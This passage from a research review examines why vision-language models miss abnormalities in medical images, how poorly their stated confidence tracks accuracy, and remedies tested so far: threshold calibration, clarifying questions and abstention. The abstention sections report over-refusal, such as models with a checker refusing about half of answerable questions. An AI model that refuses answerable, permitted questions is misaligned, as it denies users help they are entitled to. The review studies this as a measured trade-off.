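McLaughlin and colleagues' pneumonia test, which used 50 X-rays with pneumonia and 50 without, shows how easily the threshold can move. When "Pneumonia" was option A and "No pneumonia" was option B, MedGemma's scores imply that it found 6 of the 50 cases. When the options were reversed, it found about 25. It raised no false alarms with either order, so the threshold in the first version had made it miss cases it could detect. LLaVA-Med did not distinguish X-rays with pneumonia from those without. Its scores imply that it chose "No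 pneumonia" for every X-ray in both multiple-choice versions and answered "yes" for every X-ray when asked directly whether pneumonia was present.

In another experiment, each model described the image freely and GPT-5.1 inferred the diagnosis from the description alone. This raised F1 by 10 to 23 points on the tasks of medium difficulty, so the descriptions contained some evidence that the models had not used when answering directly. On the hardest tasks, F1 remained low. McLaughlin and colleagues also examined the output of the image encoders and found that diseases were easier to separate in some datasets than in others, which suggests that weak visual representations are a second cause.

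### Confidence that follows the answer

A default answer would be less dangerous if the model reported low confidence when it was wrong. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, tested this with eight open VLMs on 3,888 brain MRI slices. Of these, 840 showed a tumour or a related change, 366 came from the same patients but showed neither, and 2,682 came from healthy volunteers. The models had to say whether a slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality and state their confidence from 0 to 100.

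Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected 4.2% of the abnormal slices and correctly answered "no" for 98.4% of the other slices from the same patients, so its tendency to answer "no" is not limited to X-rays. Its stated confidence averaged only about 70%, far below the 97.6% that Kale and Bajwa calculated from its tokens, but the two figures are not directly comparable because both the images and the method differed. MedGemma-4B's stated confidence averaged 95%, but it missed more than half of the abnormal slices.

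In the four models for which Sabbaghziarani and colleagues had detailed figures, confidence depended mostly on which answer the model gave. Gemma-4-12B averaged 96.9% when it correctly reported an abnormality and 97.0% when it wrongly reported one. Its "no" answers averaged 90.5% whether they were right or wrong. Such confidence can still appear to predict accuracy. For confidence c and correctness z (1 if right, 0 if wrong), Sabbaghziarani and colleagues split the covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together:

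Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q) × (μ_yes − μ_no) × (PPV − NPV) + within-answer terms

Here q is the share of "yes" answers, μ_yes and μ_no are the average confidence in each answer, and PPV and NPV are the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are correct. The within-answer term for "yes" is positive only if the model is more confident in its correct "yes" answers than in its wrong ones, and the same applies to the term for "no".

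For Gemma-4-12B on the patients' slices, the main term is about 0.25 × 0.065 × 0.38, or +0.006, so higher confidence is a mildly useful sign that an answer is right. On the healthy volunteers, every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is right, so PPV − NPV is −1 and the term becomes −0.016. Confidence is therefore misleading in this group, even though the model states its answers in the same way in both. The correlation between confidence and correctness changed sign between the two groups for all eight models.

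This can mislead anyone who validates a model on healthy people. On the volunteers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 84% of the time and InternVL2.5-8B 96%, so they would meet error limits of 20% and 5%, respectively, without referring any slices to a doctor. Yet InternVL2.5-8B missed 58% of the abnormal slices, and Qwen missed nearly all of them. On the patients' slices, none of the eight models had a confidence threshold above which its error rate was 5% or less. With a limit of 10%, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24% of the slices without referral, and every other model at most 2.5%.

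Stated confidence was also a poor indicator that a model might miss a small lesion. Qwen3.6-27B's detection rate was nearly twice as high for the largest lesions as for the smallest, but its average confidence rose only from 95% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. The labels came from outlines based on several kinds of scan, so some abnormalities may not have been visible on the slice the model received. However, keeping only large lesions and clearly separate negative slices did not change the result for the 5% limit in the four models tested this way.

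Wang and Li found similar overconfidence on chest X-rays. Qwen2-VL stated 100% confidence in 89% of its answers, and 74% of those contained an invented or omitted finding. The expected calibration error was 0.725 for Qwen2-VL and 0.411 for GPT-5.1. It was only 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash, even though that model defaulted to "yes" on the targeted questions.

Larger models are not reliably better calibrated. On three sets of medical questions, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 56% with 2 billion parameters to 65% with 32 billion, while its confidence rose from 86% to 95%, according to *Hallucination-Aware Calibration*, the project page of a 2026 study. Training can make calibration worse. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (training on questions with checkable answers), a Qwen model stated full confidence on 1,060 of 1,061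 questions and MedGemma on all 1,061.

### Better confidence estimates

Researchers can also estimate confidence with a separate tool. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy*, compared seven methods on five open VLMs and three sets of medical questions. Three use only prompts, including P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is true. The other four use probes of the model's internal activity, and the researchers trained these probes on questions about everyday photographs.

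The methods performed almost equally well by AUROC. On the broadest set of questions, P(True) scored 0.619 and the best probe, BICR, scored 0.629. They differed much more in how often they were confident in wrong answers. P(True) gave more than 80% confidence to between 41% and 45% of wrong answers, and BICR to between 1% and 4%. BICR's training penalises confidence that stays high when the image is blacked out, so its score partly reflects whether the model used the image, which other methods do not necessarily capture. In a chest X-ray audit, Lotfinia and colleagues found that models were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the area a radiologist had marked than in those that did not.

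Good confidence estimates could not make up for a model that rarely recognised disease. On SLAKE, a set of questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans, BICR could select 35% of all answers while keeping errors among them to 20%. The models named the type of scan correctly 83% of the time, so a hospital that accepted a 20% error rate could use all of those answers. But they were right on only 43% of the questions about abnormalities, and no usable share of those answers met the limit. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to mark the answers and did not check its marking against doctors' on these datasets.

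Another approach is to train the VLM itself to state better-calibrated confidence. Carman (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B on questions with the image present or absent and the text intact or altered. Calibration error fell by at least 60% without loss of accuracy.

### Calibration with and without clinical context

No published study appears to have measured a VLM's calibration on the same images with and without the patient's history. Studies that add a history usually report accuracy. The hip-fracture study also recorded stated confidence but did not calculate calibration for each version of the text.

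In the closest experiment, Vu and Balloccu (2026, *Prompts Without Evidence*) gave open VLMs the written records of 701 people with major depression and 1,071 without, and asked which group each person belonged to. One version of the prompt also said that brain MRI data were available, but the model received no scan. Earlier research had found that such scans are of little use for diagnosing depression.

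| Given to the model | ECE, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ECE, Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | 0.376 | 0.361 |
| Record and a mention of MRI | 0.164 | 0.199 |
| Record, mention, scan and measurements | 0.155 | 0.183 |

The mention alone produced more than 90% of the improvement in calibration. Given only the record, both models rarely diagnosed depression. The mention raised the probability they gave it for healthy people as well as for patients, so the lower ECE came at least partly from a shift in their default towards illness. Replacing the scan with an unrelated picture, such as a photograph of a dog, did not consistently worsen the predictions.

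A patient's history could improve calibration in the same way, by moving a model's default closer to the share of sick patients in the test. A study of the history's effect would need to report both AUROC and ECE for each version, and include histories from other patients.

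## Trials of remedies: shifting the threshold, asking for context and abstaining

Listing anomalies in the prompt, using multi-stage workflows and rebalancing training data have all raised detection rates in some tests, but often with more false alarms. Other remedies depend on a more specific cause of the tendency to answer "normal". Moving the decision threshold should help if a model ranks abnormal images above normal ones but assigns too low a prior probability to abnormality. Asking the user for more information should help if the request left out something the model could use. Abstaining should prevent false reassurance if the model can detect when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

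### Removing the model's prior

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) proposed a correction called contextual calibration for GPT-3, a text-only language model from 2020. The researchers gave GPT-3 one negative and one positive film review as examples, then put "N/A" in place of the next review. An unbiased model would have given "positive" a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave it 61.8%. They found that GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent among the examples, came near the end of the prompt or were common in its training text. With one such prompt, raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94%, so GPT-3 had ranked the reviews well and only the threshold was wrong.

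The correction needs no labelled data:

1. Keep the prompt, replace the input with one that has no content, and record the probability of each answer. (Zhao and colleagues averaged over three such inputs, including "N/A" and an empty string.)
2. Record the probability of each answer for the real input.
3. Divide each probability from step 2 by the matching one from step 1.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and choose the answer with the highest value.

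Suppose a VLM gives "normal" a probability of 0.9 and "abnormal" 0.1 for a blank image, and 0.8 and 0.2 for a patient's X-ray. Dividing the X-ray probabilities by the blank-image probabilities gives 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89 for "normal" and 0.2 / 0.1 = 2.00 for "abnormal". Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives "abnormal" a probability of 2.00 / 2.89 = 0.69, so the answer changes from "normal" to "abnormal".

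Bayes' rule explains the result. The blank image gives prior odds of 1 to 9 and the X-ray gives posterior odds of 1 to 4, so the X-ray multiplies the odds by 2.25. The correction keeps this likelihood ratio and replaces the prior with 50%. It adds 2.20 to the log-odds of every image, so the AUC doesn't change.

### Finding an input without content

The correction depends on how well the blank input captures the model's bias. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that "N/A" itself leaned towards "positive" in sentiment tasks, and that a task's subject matter can create a bias that "N/A" does not reveal. For example, medical descriptions are mostly about people with health problems, so their ordinary vocabulary may push a model towards "sick". When GPT-J, another text-only model, had to label tweets as hateful or neutral, random English words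 produced no preference, but random words from the tweets produced a 95% probability of "hate".

Their *domain-context calibration* therefore uses random words from the unlabelled test texts as the blank input, and averages over 20 such samples. On three sets of tweets, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-J's average F1 score was 56.0 without calibration and 65.9 with domain-context calibration. Contextual calibration lowered it to 30.9, so a badly chosen blank input can be worse than no correction.

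Random words can mislead too. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, looked at tasks where a model must decide whether a sentence answers a question. If "N/A" replaces both, the two match, and the model leans towards saying that one follows from the other. Random words from the test texts also failed on this task. Zhou and colleagues' alternative, batch calibration, uses real cases without their labels. It averages the log-probability of each answer over a batch and subtracts the average from each case:

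corrected score = log-probability − average log-probability in the batch

The average reflects both the model's bias and the true mix of cases. If the scores are spread evenly around their average, subtracting it will label about half of the batch "abnormal". That suits a balanced test set, but in a breast-screening clinic where 1% of women have cancer, it would recall about half of all the women screened.

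A blank image is the obvious blank input for a VLM, but different kinds of blank input give different results. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026), models answered "yes" to 48.7% of yes-or-no questions about medical images, but this share fell to 30.4% with a black image and 29.4% with an unrelated medical image. Average confidence was about 0.79 with the black image but 0.90 with the unrelated one, so the two would probably lead to different corrections.

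A model's "no" to a blank image also doesn't prove that its threshold needs changing. Lingshu-7B answered "no" to the grey image in Kale and Bajwa's audit, although its threshold for pneumothorax was already close to the best one.

### RBCorr

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) avoids both problems by using a small labelled set with equal numbers of cases for each answer. It averages each answer's log-probability over this set and subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability in every new case. Because the set is balanced, the correction doesn't depend on how common each answer is among the new cases. About 100 labelled questions were enough, and larger sets added little.

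The study tested 12 open language models on text questions. On the yes-or-no questions, the models leaned moderately towards "No" before correction. The table shows how three corrections changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. The "assistant" version had further training to follow instructions.

| Questions | Version | Accuracy before | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
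| Reading comprehension, yes or no | Original | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Reading comprehension, yes or no | Assistant | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Properties of objects, yes or no | Assistant | 86.3% | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Social sciences, four options | Original | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Social sciences, four options | Assistant | 72.6% | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

The large gains came where a strong bias hid the original model's ability. The assistant version, which is closer to the VLMs people use, had less bias to remove.

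A correction fitted to one situation seldom worked in another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if the correction kept at least 80% of both its accuracy gain and its reduction in bias. Only 10% of transfers to a different prompt format succeeded, 10% to a related model and 22% to a different dataset. A hospital that sends the same question with every X-ray could collect 50 normal and 50 abnormal images and fit a correction. Fitting one for a public chatbot would be much harder because users word their requests in many different ways.

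### What a lower threshold costs

These corrections move the threshold without improving the ranking, so signal detection theory can predict their effects. The table assumes 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them abnormal, and a model that starts with the correct prior of 10%. The correction replaces that prior with 50%.

| d′ | Abnormal found, before | False alarms, before | Abnormal found, after | False alarms, after |
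|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 396 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 69 | 278 |
| 3 | 78 | 12 | 93 | 60 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B achieved a d′ of roughly 0.3 on pneumothorax. After the correction, a model with that d′ would find more than half of the abnormal cases, but only about one in eight of its alarms would be right, hardly better than picking X-rays at random. With a d′ of 3, the corrected model would find 15 more abnormal cases and raise 48 more false alarms, which many hospitals would accept.

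The correction also discards a base rate that may be correct. In the row with a d′ of 1, total errors rise from 99 to 309, because the model's low prior for abnormal cases was correct. The extra false alarms could still be worthwhile. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a doctor should act at a probability of 10%, and with a base rate of 10% any likelihood ratio above 1 is enough. The correction sets the same threshold, but only by coincidence. With a base rate of 1% and the same harms, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 11. A blank image supplies neither the base rate in a clinic nor the harm of a miss, so someone has to provide both.

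Song and Lee's gains on surveillance video and factory parts are upper limits, because they chose their thresholds using the test labels. For pneumothorax, the threshold would have to shift a long way. In Kale and Bajwa's audit, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average margin on positive X-rays was −3.91, so "No" was typically about 50 times as probable as "Yes". A shift large enough to reverse that would also change many healthy patients' answers to "Yes", because their scores were only slightly lower.

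### Filling in what the user left out

If a sparse query causes the error, a fuller one should fix it. Choi and colleagues, who collected the 653 Korean questions, tested this by having GPT-5.1 rewrite each one using web search. The model had to keep the original intent, replace words such as "this" with what they referred to, and add relevant information from the picture. Three people then checked every rewrite against its image and corrected it. For example, one user sent a photograph and asked, "How do I remove this?" The rewrite asked how to detach the metal fitting left on a ceiling after the user had taken off a white hook.

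Rewriting the questions raised scores by 7.8 to 21.7 points across six models, and the smallest models generally gained most. Web search raised GPT-5's score on the original questions to 55.6%, two points below its score with rewritten questions, and using both raised it to 59.7%. In a pilot with 100 English questions, rewriting added only 3.2 to 6.6 points.

Part of the gain must come from help with seeing, because a question that names the object, or the video game in a screenshot, gives the model information it would otherwise have to get from the image. The radiology equivalent would be to replace "What is this?" with a question about the thin line beside the left lung, which a user could write only after spotting the line. The result therefore shows that these models do better with a fuller question, but not how much of the missing information an ordinary user could have supplied.

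Rewriting the questions also exposed weaknesses in the models' vision. Models referred to the wrong part of the image in 16.6% of errors after rewriting, up from 5.2% before. In 87% of those cases, the model had already failed on the original question, but the researchers had attributed that failure to something else, usually a missing fact.

### Training a model to ask

A VLM could ask for the missing information. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) made clear questions about photographs ambiguous, for instance by removing the words that identified the object the user meant. They then trained LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, in two stages. It first learned from examples of clarifying questions, then learned to prefer asking when the user's question was ambiguous and answering when it was clear. During testing, GPT-4 played the user. It was given the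 user's intended meaning and could reply only "yes" or "no". If the request was still ambiguous after three clarifying questions, LLaVA-1.5 had to answer anyway.

The trained 13B model scored 37.9% on the ambiguous questions, compared with 31.9% for the original. When it had to answer directly, the trained model scored 31.6%, so nearly all of the gain came from the conversation rather than the extra training. The trained model asked for clarification on 54% of the ambiguous questions, and 94% of the questions it queried were ambiguous. GPT-4o asked for clarification on 44%, and 71% of the questions it queried were ambiguous. Training therefore made needless questions rarer, but the model still answered almost half of the ambiguous questions without checking.

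These questions didn't make clear what the user wanted to know. A request to check an X-ray can be clear and still leave out the symptoms or last year's image. A useful clarifying question would be "Does the patient have chest pain?" A truthful reply could raise accuracy just by pointing to the diagnosis, as patient histories did for GPT-4V. A trial would need to pair some replies with another patient's X-ray to find out whether the model had used the image.

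### Abstaining, and the questions wrongly refused

Language models had trouble abstaining even on text-only questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose, but leaves out the dog's weight. Larger Llama models abstained hardly more often than small ones, and two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. On MediQ, a medical dataset, some models almost never abstained when they should have. A carefully written system prompt helped. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and o1, are now old.

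Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, ran a similar test with images. They took questions from university-level exams and long documents and made about half unanswerable, for example by masking the part of the image that held the answer. The table covers the 553 exam questions. The "warning" described consequences for a wrong answer, and the "checker" was a second copy of the model that could replace an answer with "I don't know". The wrongly refused shares are calculated from the reported totals.

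| Model | Prompt | Unanswerable, refused | Answerable, wrongly refused | Answerable, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Standard | 1% | 0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Warning | 42% | About 5% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Warning and checker | 90% | About 50% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | Standard | 5% | About 1% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | Warning | 37% | About 11% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | Warning and checker | 64% | About 23% | 57% |
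| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Standard | 4% | About 1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Warning | 18% | About 2% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Warning and checker | 59% | About 29% | 36% |

The warning made the models only slightly less useful, with the smallest loss for Claude, but they still answered most of the unanswerable questions. The checker caught many more of these questions but made the models much less useful. A radiology department that used Claude with the checker might get a refusal for half of the readable images.

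Models also refused more often for some kinds of gap than for others. In one of the tests with a warning, Claude refused 79% of the questions that the researchers had rewritten to be impossible to answer, but only 26% of those where they had removed part of the image. The second kind is closer to the case of an X-ray that doesn't show enough, because the wording of the question doesn't reveal the problem.

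### Models that encode a gap but still answer

A model might answer an unanswerable question because it fails to detect the gap, or because it detects the gap and answers anyway. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, tried to separate these with 1,404 pairs of physics questions about simulated videos. One item in each pair has a definite answer. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question asks for something the video can't show. Their score penalises needless refusals:

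score = accuracy × max(0, share of unanswerable refused − share of answerable refused)

A model scores zero if it always refuses or never refuses. The table shows how 5 of the 16 VLMs responded when prompted to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Unanswerable refused: standard | Unanswerable refused: told it may abstain | Answerable refused: standard | Answerable refused: told it may abstain |
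|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 30% | 86% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% | 39% | 1.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 2.8% | 25.6% |

With one added instruction, the large models abstained on many of the unanswerable questions they had previously answered, and they refused few answerable ones. The small models refused more answerable questions, and Gemma refused a quarter of them. Needless refusals would probably be more common for X-rays with faint findings, because the answerable videos show the outcome plainly.

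Linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states separated answerable from unanswerable items with an AUC of up to 0.91, even when the researchers trained and tested the probe on different kinds of scene. The probes worked about as well on items that the model had wrongly answered. Pramono and colleagues then changed the hidden states, the step missing from the pneumothorax audit. They took the average difference between the hidden states for unanswerable and answerable items, v, and added a multiple of it while the model wrote:

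new hidden state = old hidden state + α × v

With the prompt that allowed abstention, adding v to answerable items raised refusals from 11% to 54%, and subtracting it from unanswerable items lowered them from 67% to 32%. The signal therefore affects the answer. But both interventions deliberately made the model behave worse, so they don't show that steering is a remedy. With the standard prompt, adding v barely changed Qwen's refusals (0% to 1%) but raised LLaVA-Video-7B's from 13% to 50%.

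He and Chen did base a remedy on such a signal. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered questions about photographs directly, its hidden states separated answerable from unanswerable ones with an AUC of 0.90. They trained the model to begin each reply with a token for "answerable" or "unanswerable" and to keep the rest consistent with it. The share of correct decisions to answer or abstain rose from 57% to 86% for the 3B model and from 59% to 89% for the 7B model. The test set had 150 questions of each kind, so the trained 3B model can have wrongly refused at most 27% of the answerable ones. The training and test questions came from the same source, which probably helped.

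### Steering towards abstention

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, steered LLaVA-1.6 7B during use without changing its weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. With a separate set of questions about photographs, they looked for features that were more active when the model correctly abstained and others that were more active when it correctly answered. While the model processed a new prompt, they strengthened three abstention features and weakened three answering features. To limit needless refusals, a gate made the change larger when the abstention features were already active.

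The researchers compared this with simpler methods on UNK-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with an "Unanswerable" option.

| Method | Answerable, correct | Unanswerable, refused |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Instruction to abstain if unsure | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Fixed bonus for "Unanswerable" | 31.2% | 43.3% |
| Threshold on P(True) | 30.4% | 48.5% |
| Steering without the autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% |
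| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% |

The fixed bonus only shifts the threshold, so it makes a good control for Dr. No. Both methods lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about six points, but Dr. No gained 17 points on unanswerable ones, compared with 10 for the bonus. This suggests that its features did somewhat more than make the model refuse more often. Dr. No's advantage over the other methods was small. The instruction to abstain had worked well for large models on physics videos, but it nearly stopped this older model from answering at all.

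Dr. No's success depended on why the question was unanswerable. Hasanov and colleagues used MM-UPD, a benchmark that pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version, and measured the share of pairs in which the model handled both correctly. When the question didn't fit the image, steering raised this share from 53.4% to 57.6%, while the fixed bonus lowered it to 39.6%. When the question was sensible but the right option was absent, the bonus did better than steering (37.5% against 30.2%).

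### Few trials with medical images

None of these abstention benchmarks measures whether abstaining reduces missed disease. If a pneumothorax is visible on an X-ray, the question is answerable, so a model that abstains only on unanswerable questions should still reply, and may wrongly say "no". Abstaining would help only if the model also abstained when its reading was unreliable, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's high confidence about pneumothorax suggests that it would not.

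The closest medical trial used the 200 skin images with a masked lesion. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* reports that MedGemma-4B abstained in 12% of cases when asked for a diagnosis directly and in 72% when told to describe the image first. Abstaining was always right because every lesion was hidden, so the trial didn't measure how often the model would also have declined to diagnose visible lesions.

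Most of the other remedies have even less medical evidence. Their developers tested contextual calibration, domain-context calibration and RBCorr on text, and batch calibration on text and general image classification. The tests of clarifying questions and Dr. No's visual tests used general images, and TRAPSBench used simulated physics. Only 21 of the 653 Korean questions concerned health. Clinical medicine was one of ten exam subjects in the test by Madhusudhan and colleagues. Song and Lee's threshold results are the only ones here from surveillance or factory inspection.

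We therefore don't know whether a correction fitted to one set of X-rays would work at another hospital, or whether a VLM asked to "describe this image" would ask for the patient's history. A trial could test one model on the same balanced set of X-rays under three conditions: with a fixed threshold correction, with the option to ask questions, and with the option to abstain. It would have to count missed findings, false alarms and refusals separately for normal and abnormal patients, because a refusal sends an abnormal case to a doctor but only adds work when the case is normal.
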